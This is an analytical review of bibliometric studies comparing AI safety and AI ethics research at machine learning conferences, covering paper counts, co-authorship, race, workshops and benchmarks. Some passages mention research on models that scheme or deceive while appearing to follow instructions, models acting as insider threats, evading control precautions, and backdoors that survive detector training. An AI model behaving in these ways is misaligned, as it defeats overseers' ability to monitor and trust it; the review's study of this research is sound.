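In differential privacy, setting $\epsilon = 0.1$ means that adding or removing one patient's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. Researchers can prove that a method meets this limit and then compete for the best accuracy at the same $\epsilon$, much as they do on adversarial examples. Many fairness papers also use a numerical measure, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. No comparable measure exists for whether tenants had a real say in the design of a system that screens them.

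Fairness and privacy count as adopted, but mainly in forms that suit a machine learning paper. The AI safety agendas explain little of this adoption, since they treated both topics as neighbouring fields with their own researchers, and the AIES and FAccT conferences had existed since 2018.

### Safety overtakes ethics

Silva and Oduro report that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers while safety grew. By their counts, the ethics share was 4.6% in 2020, averaged 6.4% from 2021 to 2024, and was 6.0% in 2025. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

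The lead of 69 papers is uncertain because both totals depend on the confirmation step, the study's least reliable label. The lead is much larger at the general conferences, with 1,255 papers against 836 ethics papers. The three specialised ethics conferences published the other 377 ethics papers.

Safety doesn't seem to have grown at the expense of ethics. Ethics papers made up 4.2% of accepted papers at the seven general conferences in 2025, compared with an average of about 4.1% over the previous five years. The increase in safety's share probably came from the roughly nine in ten papers on neither subject.

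### The argument about racial harm

Silva and Oduro collected their data to test an argument about race. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They argue that AI safety does the same by treating harm that would reach this man as a catastrophe, and harm to Black people as bias, which belongs to another field.

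They derived three expectations from this and specified what would contradict each one. They expected research on racial harm not to appear in the venues that publish safety research. They expected safety papers to rarely use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits, which is where much of the evidence of harm to Black communities comes from. They also expected papers to describe racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics, even when a safety measure causes it.

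Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, and none makes race central or names a Black community. About 1% of the safety papers use data from participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254, although they account for 2.5% of all papers in the study. The four machine learning conferences published only 30.

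Some of this follows from the definitions, because the rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they say don't depend on the class labels, but one of them, how often safety papers mention race, clearly does.

The vocabulary measure is better, but it isn't fully independent of the papers' classes either. The language model recorded vocabulary separately, but its instructions included each paper's existing class, and the second model, which checked the labels, also received that class. Both could have been more likely to choose "ethics" for papers already labelled as ethics. Rerunning the models without the class would show whether this happened.

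Measuring by venue avoids this problem, but the comparison with 2.5% exaggerates the result. A better baseline is the 34% of all ethics papers that specialised conferences publish. They publish 55% of the papers on race, which is still a large difference. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers, so the difference doesn't mean that the research is shrinking.

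Two findings are harder to attribute to the definitions. One safety topic, tests for harm and trustworthiness, explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial subject. Several papers also report that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks harmless sentences in one dialect is a faulty safeguard under any definition, but the papers documenting this fault were published as ethics research.

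### Who works with whom

Safety researchers might learn of such faults sooner if they wrote papers with ethics researchers. To measure how often this happens, Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of links stayed within one community. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links were to other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% were to other ethics researchers.

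They compared this with two kinds of random network. One kept the links but shuffled the community labels among the authors. The other rewired the links at random but kept the number of links each author had. The real network was more divided than either.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Their own table makes this impossible to accept. It lists 1,233 of the authors as pure safety (27%), 1,003 as pure ethics (22%) and 2,328 as mixed (51%). If mixed authors formed a third group, the three percentages would have no fixed relation to each other. With only two groups, the shares for safety, $s$, and ethics, $e$, determine the overall share:

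$$H = \frac{\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{e}{1-e}}{\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{e}{1-e} + 1} = \frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 0.831.$$

This matches the published 83.1%. The same formula reproduces every overall share in their table to within 0.1 percentage points, for both author and paper networks, so they must have counted two groups.

The analysis can't simply have dropped the mixed authors, because then 100% of collaborations would be within one community. A pure safety author has no papers containing an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none containing a safety keyword, so the two can never have written a paper together. The analysis most likely assigned each mixed author to the community with more keyword matches. In that case, many of the collaborations within one community involve people who have worked on both subjects.

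The labels and the links also come from the same papers, so when two people write a safety paper together, it links them and makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Shuffling the labels removes this relationship between labels and links, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field.

However, the 51% figure overstates the real overlap. A single abstract that contains "transparency" or "misinformation" is enough to classify a safety researcher as mixed, and the chance of this rises with each additional paper. About 9% of authors with only one paper are mixed.

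Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, where a few people write with very many others, rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics.

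The study's figures on distance show a similar problem. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with the 21.5% expected under random labels. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers. The two communities probably collaborate less than they could, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

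### Whether the two fields write about the same things

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that the two groups became more similar on average over the years. A program turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and they calculated the cosine similarity of each ethics paper to each safety paper from the same year. This measure is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper, but ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way.

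Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI safety and AI ethics may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. The way they collected the papers could also have contributed to the apparent convergence. Their ethics papers come from AIES and FAccT throughout, but nearly all the safety papers published after their 2023 review must come from their list of laboratories and individual researchers. This change of source could have made the safety papers more similar to the ethics papers even if no researcher changed subject. A shift towards chatbots in both fields would have a similar effect, because two abstracts about language models resemble each other even if one is about jailbreaks and the other about stereotypes.

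One researcher also read every title and abstract and assigned categories of risk. This identified several concerns that ethics and safety papers share, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, changing data and malicious use, though the two fields often approach them differently. For opaque models, for instance, ethics papers examine whether a person can understand and contest a decision, while safety papers examine what the model is computing.

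The co-authorship study measures collaboration and the content study measures subject matter, so the two are compatible. Neither is precise enough to show whether the gap is closing. There are small signs of contact outside both datasets, such as an ICLR 2026 workshop on algorithmic fairness in alignment procedures and AI agents.

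## Topics that rarely reach conference proceedings

Unlike machine ethics, the following seven topics have their own categories in the conference datasets, but each contains few papers:

- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack.
- Research on scheming and deception studies whether a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions.
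- Agent foundations is the theory of idealised agents.
- Control research designs precautions that should work even if a model tries to get round them.
- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a habit of lying, so that they can study it.
- Biorisk research deals with AI that could help somebody make a biological weapon.
- AI welfare research asks whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account.

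| Topic | AI Safety Research Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| All seven | 135 (5.8% of safety papers) | 69 (3.2% of safety papers) |

That is about one accepted paper in 400 in the Tracker and one in 1,000 in Silva and Oduro's data, so none of the seven counts as adopted. The numbers may be low because few people work on these topics, because researchers publish this work elsewhere, or because the classifiers put their papers under larger topics.

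### How far to trust a count of two

Chance alone makes such small counts unreliable. With two control papers in six years, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.2 to 7 papers per six years.

Classification errors matter at least as much. If Silva and Oduro's model had mislabeled one in 500 of the other safety papers as control papers, it would have added four false ones, twice the total it reported. The model evidently made fewer such errors, but nobody knows how many real control papers it missed.

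Their check with a second language model can't settle this. It covered a random sample of 100 of the roughly 3,170 candidate safety papers, which should have included about two papers from all seven topics combined and probably none on control. The check also compared only groups of topics, so it would have missed a control paper labelled as safeguards, which is in the same group.

The Tracker also lacks two of Silva and Oduro's categories, tests of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and audits (13 papers). Its model has to put a paper that tests chatbots for harmful advice somewhere else, perhaps under dangerous-capability evaluations. This could explain much of the gap between 55 and 11. The Tracker's extra year probably explains some of the rest, since 2026 supplied 43% of its safety papers.

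### Do too few people work on these topics?

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates how many people work full-time on each of about 70 research agendas. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and don't claim to be specialists.

An estimated 30–60 people work on tests for scheming and 30–80 on tests for deception, though the same person can count towards both. Two interpretability agendas, reverse engineering and sparse coding, have an estimated 150–300 people between them. Including other interpretability agendas might double that number, but the difference in the number of people probably still wouldn't explain why the Tracker has 19 times as many papers on interpretability as on scheming and deception.

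A shortage of people is an even worse explanation for the low count of dangerous-capability evaluations, since Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work on capability tests. A shortage could explain the low count for control, but Arb's estimate of 5–50 people is too wide to tell. Arb gives no estimate for model organisms or AI welfare. Its review leaves out AI rights, although it lists a model-welfare team at Anthropic.

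### Work published outside the main tracks

Arb Research also lists papers, forum posts and company reports from the year to 30 November 2025. These lists allow a rough test of whether work on the seven topics is unusually likely to appear outside the main conferences. The whole review has about 800 links, and Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers at the 2025 conferences, or 1.6 for every link. If each topic reached the conferences as often as safety research in general, it would have about 1.6 conference papers in 2025 for every output listed.

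| Agenda in Arb Research's review | Listed outputs | Expected conference papers, 2025 | Found by Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 35 | 2 |
| Scheming and deception tests | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Capability tests | 34 | 54 | 11 (115 with harm tests and audits) |
| Tests for knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10 | 1 (biorisk) |
| Agent foundations | 10 | 16 | 37, of which 8 in 2025 |

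Control has the largest gap. The Tracker has only nine control papers in total, even though it covers the 2026 ICLR and ICML, where some 2025 work may have first reached a conference. The type of work is probably one reason, since at least seven of the 22 control outputs have "safety case" in their titles. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which is easier to publish as a report than as a machine learning paper with experiments.

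The expected numbers are probably too high, though. Arb Research searched for preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts on two forums where safety researchers write. This search favours topics popular among insiders, so it would find most work on control but miss many university papers on jailbreaks. The lists also repeat items, and capability tests include work on ordinary skills such as programming. These problems probably don't fully explain a gap as large as the one for control, but they might explain the gap for scheming and deception.

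Company publications have a different mix of topics from conference papers. The review has 48 entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Judging by their titles, at least eight (one in six) are about deception, sabotage or dangerous capabilities. In Silva and Oduro's data, control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 1.3% of safety papers. Arb Research selected the review's entries for their relevance to advanced AI, which exaggerates the contrast. But counts of conference papers also omit OpenAI's system cards, the long reports it publishes alongside new models, which according to the review now contain much of its public safety work.

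Some of the missing work may be at the same conferences, in the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Silva and Oduro exclude those tracks, and the Tracker seems to do the same, since its totals of accepted papers nearly match theirs. Dangerous-capability evaluations are often benchmarks, so this exclusion probably affects them more than the other six topics. Counting those tracks would be the easiest way to improve the figures.

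The evidence for this explanation is good for control, reasonable for dangerous-capability evaluations, and weak for biorisk, where even the review lists only six outputs. This evidence doesn't replace a count of preprints by topic, which would show how much work exists.

### Papers filed under larger topics

Many safety papers could go under several topics. Arb Research lists two papers under both scheming and red-teaming: *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether language models would act as insider threats, and a paper on training models not to scheme. A classifier limited to one label may well assign red-teaming to both.

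Even a few such choices would greatly change the paper count for a small class. If 5% of Silva and Oduro's 422 red-teaming papers were really about scheming, the count for scheming would rise from 14 to 35. If a fifth of the Tracker's 53 monitoring papers belonged under control, the count for control would rise from nine to about 20.

Model organisms are especially easy to undercount because researchers often build them to study something else. The review has no agenda for them, but it lists one paper with "model organisms" in its title under emergent misalignment and another under lie detectors. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more generally. The conference datasets have no category for this, so papers on emergent misalignment could end up under model organisms, alignment training or interpretability.

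Silva and Oduro conclude that peer-reviewed AI safety papers almost never address the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public. This conclusion is too strong, because their topic categories describe the kind of research more often than the danger it addresses. A paper on stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for a nerve agent is about catastrophic misuse, but they would probably classify it as red-teaming or safeguards.

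Their model could also record a second topic for each paper, and counting those topics would show how much work the main labels miss. Some of the seven counts might double or triple, but control would still have only a handful of papers among nearly 70,000.

### Agent foundations

Of the seven topics, only agent foundations was already a visible part of safety research in 2020. Its output has barely changed since, with six papers in 2020, 23 from 2021 to 2024 and eight in 2025. To keep its 2020 share of 17.6% of safety papers, it would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

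The topic did lose ground at the conferences as a whole, because they accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020:

$$\frac{6}{6{,}946} \approx 0.086\%, \qquad \frac{8}{20{,}160} \approx 0.040\%.$$

Its share of all accepted papers therefore fell by about half. Even this drop could be chance. If the true share had stayed the same, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance that at least six of the 14 papers came from 2020.

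Agent foundations produces few papers largely because few researchers work on it. Andrew Critch, who has written papers on the subject, estimated in a 2020 post that about half of the world's progress came from MIRI, where only a few people worked on it and most work went unpublished. Critch saw little growth at universities and expected little more by default, which fits the conference counts so far.

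These topics rarely appear in conference proceedings partly because researchers publish the work elsewhere. Arb Research's review lists ten outputs under agent foundations, including several forum posts and a retrospective on a research fellowship. It estimates that one neighbouring theory has three full-time researchers and that others have between one and ten each.

The count may also be too low because of how Critch defines the topic. He includes decision theory, game theory and bounded rationality, and his examples come mostly from MIRI and two university groups, at Duke and Cornell. A game theory paper from one of those groups might never mention advanced AI, and then Silva and Oduro's model should class it as general machine learning.

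### Critch's forecasts and the counts

In the same post, Critch scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020 and forecast their scores for 2030. A high score means technical progress is far behind what he thinks reducing existential risk requires. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) | Nearest count from Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
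| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 papers in 2020, 8 in 2025 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 19 in 2020, about 417 in 2025 (with monitoring) |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 194 on accountability and transparency, 178 on auditing |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | About 130 in 2020, 490 in 2025 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | No category |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | No category |
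| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 398 on alignment training |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 | No category |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | 19 on multi-agent safety, a narrower topic |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | No category |

Of the seven small topics, only agent foundations is on his list. He scored only areas where groups were already writing up results, and the Tracker's makers report that work on scheming and dangerous capabilities started from essentially zero. His list therefore can't show whether anyone foresaw the growth or neglect of the other six. Computational social choice, which designs algorithms for group decisions such as voting, has a long literature, but the safety datasets leave most of it out.

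Preference learning shows that a loose match between categories can mislead. Critch considered it hardly neglected in 2020, yet Silva and Oduro found at most six papers that year on alignment training, attacks, defences and tests for harmful behaviour combined. These accounts are compatible because Critch included methods that companies use to predict what their customers want, which he thought the advertising industry would always pay for. Toner and Acharya's reward-learning clusters, mostly from robotics, also suggest that the wider area was already busy.

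Three areas have usable counts for both 2020 and 2025. He expected neglect to fall by four points for interpretability and by one point each for fairness and agent foundations. The number of interpretability papers grew fastest by far, followed by fairness papers, while the number on agent foundations hardly increased. He was right that interpretability would attract far more work and agent foundations would not, but three areas are too few to test his judgement in general.

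Whether interpretability will become less neglected in Critch's sense is harder to predict. He scored technical progress rather than "buzz". He thought buzz could predict progress by drawing people in, but the two can diverge, as they did for adversarial examples. For interpretability to score 2 by 2030, its methods would have to come close to meeting the need he described, which is hard to judge without an agreed measure of success.

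## Who writes the papers, and which workshops and venues grew

The growth in safety papers counts as adoption only if much of it came from researchers outside safety organisations. The AI Safety Research Tracker tested this by checking whether each safety paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a safety organisation or funder behind it.

### Papers with and without a safety organisation behind them

The makers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A paper may name OpenAI only because it tests an attack on one of OpenAI's chatbots, so a language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a mere mention. It also identified the organisation that had probably led the work.

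About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable text had a verified link. Exact figures are given only for 2019 and 2026, but subtracting these from the totals gives a rough figure for the years between.

| Year | Safety papers with full text | Linked to a safety organisation or funder | Not linked | Share not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 2020–2025 | 1,320 | about 445 | about 875 | about 66% |
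| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 954 | 150 | 804 | 84% |

Linked papers increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, and unlinked papers about 200-fold. These multiples are unreliable because the 2019 counts were only five and four. The 804 unlinked papers in 2026 made up 6.7% of everything ICLR and ICML accepted that year, more than the 6.1% that all safety papers made up in 2025. Safety's share would therefore have risen in 2026 even without the linked papers.

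The makers say the linked share is "slightly shrinking", which understates a fall from over half to about a sixth. The 2019 share is based on nine papers and has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 86%, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The drop from about a third in 2020–2025 to 16% in 2026 is suspiciously steep. The two figures may use slightly different tests, since the makers describe the 600 papers as having a verified connection and the 150 as having an organisation or funder "behind them". Some links may also be missing because of a name change. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker credited in 120 of the papers, now calls itself Coefficient Giving, the name that Arb Research gives for its own funder. If the Tracker's list had only the old name, and all 120 papers were therefore from before 2026, then at the same rate the search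 would have missed about 86 papers in 2026. Adding them would raise the linked share to about 25%, still below the earlier third.

The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would leave about 787 unlinked papers in 2026 instead of 804. The linked share would have stayed at a third only if the search had missed more than half of that year's links.

The 10% doesn't cover organisations that were never on the Tracker's list, so a new safety group that nobody had added would look like an outsider. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset, traces the field through about 115 organisations, including funders, policy institutes and government bodies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used 35 laboratories and other organisations for their collection of safety papers.

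### Company and university laboratories

MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). MATS is a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, and Mila is an AI institute in Montreal with close ties to the city's universities. The companies come out ahead when any affiliation counts, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. This is partly because a company counts as leading a paper only if its own authors led it, while a fellowship programme can count as the leader even if its name appears only in the acknowledgements. The makers also admit that their classifier credited Mila with too many papers.

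MATS clearly belongs to the safety community. It is debatable whether Mila and Google DeepMind belong there or in the mainstream, because they employ safety researchers but also many people who work on other things. Counting every paper led by those two as mainstream would raise the unlinked share for 2019–2026 from 74% to at most 78%, so their classification hardly affects the overall result.

The choice of who counts as an insider matters more under a broad definition of safety. ETO lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety articles. Tsinghua University is fifth, and the rest of the top ten are American institutions. Carnegie Mellon comes first when ETO counts only highly cited articles. None of these is a dedicated safety organisation. They are also among the largest producers of AI research in general, so their place on the list doesn't show any special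 interest in safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of 35 organisations includes Google Research, Meta and Mila, so it would make Google, ETO's largest producer, an insider.

Selecting papers by organisation can also include one of a researcher's papers and leave out another. According to a comment on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the database included AugMix, a training method by Hendrycks and others, but left out a paper on common image corruptions with the same first author and publication year. The corruptions paper had four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Searching by affiliation has the same weakness, because one co-author can change a paper's classification.

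Even the papers that safety researchers recommend to one another come from many institutions. *What holds AI safety together* collected 200 papers by starting from landmark works and following social media, safety forums and the publications of prominent researchers, then checked the collection against four reading lists. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, about three times the number of organisations in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. A few reports with dozens of authors could account for many of the 363 institutions, but there are too many for all of them to be safety organisations.

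The Tracker counts papers by a professor with an Open Philanthropy grant as linked, even though the professor works outside the dedicated organisations. The 804 papers could therefore understate how much outsiders wrote, though some of those professors might return to other subjects if the grants stopped. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of all safety papers, and the next philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, have ten and eight. Most of the growth therefore doesn't seem to depend directly on philanthropic grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also finds that money and research attention rarely rise together, and that one often follows the other by years, so a grant in the acknowledgements is weak evidence of who started a topic.

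The makers report links only for safety as a whole, and subfields may differ. Interpretability made up 44% of research in one MATS programme before the summer of 2024, so it probably has more links than average. But even if every MATS-led paper were about interpretability, those papers would make up only 7% of the Tracker's 657 interpretability papers. The makers' data and code are public, so counting links by subfield would be easy, and it would be useful.

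### Safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI

Workshops are further evidence of who took an interest in AI safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a dedicated safety research centre in Cambridge, co-organised the SafeAI workshop at the AAAI conference in January 2019. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) describes such workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field, and reports that 22 papers were presented. Researchers from outside dedicated safety organisations took part, including a team from IBM Research that won the best-paper award for a method of detecting backdoors.

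The sessions covered a wide range of topics from the start. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists one on automated driving, one on adversarial machine learning, and one that included the safety of artificial general intelligence. A sister workshop, AISafety, meets at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The computer science bibliography dblp lists its proceedings for 2019, 2020 and 2021.

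Neither workshop seems to have grown much. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the fifth SafeAI received 48 submissions and accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters. Those 28 presentations were six more than in 2019, while the number of safety papers at the three main conferences rose from 9 to 101. The IJCAI workshop received 11 submissions in 2024 and accepted eight, according to *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024).

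The number of accepted papers partly depends on how many talks fit into the schedule, so submissions would be a better measure of growth. Researchers may also have adopted safety topics even if a workshop is small, because someone whose safety paper can get into ICLR has less reason to publish it in workshop proceedings. SafeAI's reviewing was lighter than at a main conference, with at least two reviewers per paper who knew the authors' names. It still accepted only 35% of submissions as full papers, compared with 20–30% at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

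Judging by their titles, about ten of the 28 papers at SafeAI 2023 deal with adversarial attacks, poisoned training data or backdoors. Another six or so are about unfamiliar inputs, changing data or uncertainty, two are about learning rewards, and three are about safety assurance or datasets for cars and medical devices. The programme committee included people from Airbus, BMW and NASA as well as from universities, which fits this mix. Workshops like this may remain one of the few outlets for safety assurance at AI conferences, since an argument that a medical device is safe enough doesn't look much like a normal machine learning paper.

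The organisers also invited work on making AI systems "more ethically aligned", but none of the 28 titles is about moral decisions by machines. In 2024 the organisers asked whether engineers need to specify a bounded morality for AI systems, and none of that workshop's eight papers seems to address this. So machine ethics didn't appear even at workshops where the organisers invited it and had fewer submissions to choose from than the main tracks did.

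### Workshops on the 2021 agenda and on interpretability

Of these meetings, the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 came most clearly from a safety agenda. The organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, uses categories from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, such as alignment and systemic safety, with nearly the same definitions. It also explains to readers of a safety forum how academic workshops work, so the organisers were evidently trying to bring safety researchers into the conference as well as to interest conference researchers in safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include the workshop's papers from 2022 to 2024 in their list of safety organisations, so the workshop's existence is weak evidence that outsiders had taken up the agenda.

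Interpretability has several workshops. BlackboxNLP, which began in 2018, covers the analysis of language models, and its *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025. Mechanistic interpretability got its own academic workshop at ICML 2024. The organisers' announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, calls this a "lagging indicator" of the topic's legitimacy. The workshop invited software, datasets and negative results as well as ordinary papers.

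*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition at ICML 2026, reports that the second, at NeurIPS 2025, drew over 600 attendees. That is a large audience for a workshop, but attendance doesn't show how many of them do such research. Counting the workshop's papers would not settle this either. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the organisers welcome papers that the ICML main track has already accepted, so adding workshop papers to main-track papers would count some of them twice.

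Computer vision researchers have organised a similar workshop at CVPR, one of their main conferences. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* appears as a project on Manifund, a site where donors fund research. A new workshop can therefore depend partly on money from outside the conference.

The table lists these meetings and two dedicated conferences. A dash means the number is not in the sources named here, though the organisers may have published it elsewhere.

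| Subject | Workshop or conference | First held | Submitted | Accepted or presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in general | SafeAI at AAAI | 2019 | 48 (2023) | 22 (2019), 28 (2023) |
| AI safety in general | AISafety at IJCAI | 2019, by its earliest listed proceedings | 11 (2024) | 8 (2024) |
| The 2021 agenda | ML Safety at NeurIPS | 2022 | – | – |
| Interpretability of language models | BlackboxNLP | 2018 | – | 28 full papers (2025) |
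| Mechanistic interpretability | Workshops at ICML and NeurIPS | 2024 | – | – |
| Security, privacy and trustworthy models | Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) | 2023 | – | – |
| Safety and ethics together | Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | 2025 | – | – |

In interpretability, one workshop came before growth in the main track and another came after it. BlackboxNLP started two years before ACL and EMNLP created their interpretability track. The mechanistic interpretability workshop started after interpretability had become the Tracker's largest safety topic in 2023. An early workshop doesn't guarantee quick growth, since attacks on learning systems stayed a small subject for years after the 2007 NeurIPS workshop.

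### Dedicated conferences and submission tracks

Roytburg and Miller group SaTML with the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT as venues specific to safety and ethics. They address their call for collaboration to the IASEAI community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention IASEAI as an existing effort to bring safety and ethics together. SaTML and IASEAI's conference both give safety researchers somewhere to publish or meet, but neither is devoted to safety alone, so their growth would be hard to assign to any one subfield.

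Submission tracks and subject areas at the general conferences are better evidence of adoption, because the conference itself reviews the papers. AAAI introduced a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023, four years after the first SafeAI workshop, and one on AI alignment in 2025. ICLR 2025 grouped alignment with fairness, safety and privacy in one subject area and gave interpretability its own. NeurIPS has listed safety, fairness and privacy together under the social and economic aspects of machine learning. These categories show that organisers expect such papers, but they are so broad that a rise in ICLR's combined category could come entirely from papers on fairness or entirely from papers on jailbreaks.

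### Do benchmarks bring in ordinary researchers?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, has pursued a strategy for interesting outsiders that an early staff member described in a personal account in 2022. Philosophers and other conceptual researchers first work out what the problem is. Somebody then turns it into something measurable, usually a benchmark. Machine learning researchers can then try to improve on the last result, as most of their papers already do. On this view, they needn't care about catastrophic risk as long as work that scores well on the benchmark helps to reduce it.

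Adversarial robustness had shared tests and drew in many outsiders, which seems to support this view. But RobustBench can't have started the growth, because it appeared in 2020, when Carlini's list already had more than 1,000 papers. Shared sets of images and limits on the attacker may have helped earlier, though striking demonstrations of the attacks were also attracting attention at the time.

Machine ethics didn't become popular with machine learning researchers, despite the ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI benchmarks and $100,000 in prize money for methods that recognise morally ambiguous situations. Submissions for the prize were open until May 2023, and two years later the subject's share of conference papers was still tiny.

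The kind of benchmark may explain the difference. Larger models tend to score higher on everyday ethical knowledge, so a university group with a clever method may lose to a company. Defending an image classifier was cheaper and left more room for new methods. CAIS seems to have recognised the cost problem, since it also planned to give academics computing power and engineering support. But this explanation rests on comparing two subfields that differ in many other ways, including how many researchers have any training in ethics.

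Interpretability also counts against the claim, because it grew quickly without an agreed measure of success. So a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for growth, although it may still help. Out-of-distribution detection is probably the best evidence for CAIS's view, since a large literature followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple baseline. A fair test would compare the number of papers by unlinked authors before and after each benchmark came out, including benchmarks that nobody used.

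People also dispute whether researchers attracted by benchmarks end up working on the original problem. A reader of the CAIS account worried that academics would pursue methods that win a competition now but fail on much more capable systems. The example was a contest to find trojans (backdoors) in neural networks. The organisers hoped it would be practice for detecting models that hide their intentions. The reader replied that developers need to prevent such models from arising, and that repeatedly training against a detector may only produce a model that the detector misses.

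The staff member agreed that trojans were not yet a good stand-in for deception, partly because a brute-force search could find the trigger too easily, but expected the early work to lead to more relevant research. The staff member also suggested keeping some detectors out of training and using them only as a final check. Counting papers can't resolve this disagreement about the value of the work. A hundred papers on a trojan benchmark would show that researchers had adopted trojan detection, even if none of their methods could catch a deceptive model.
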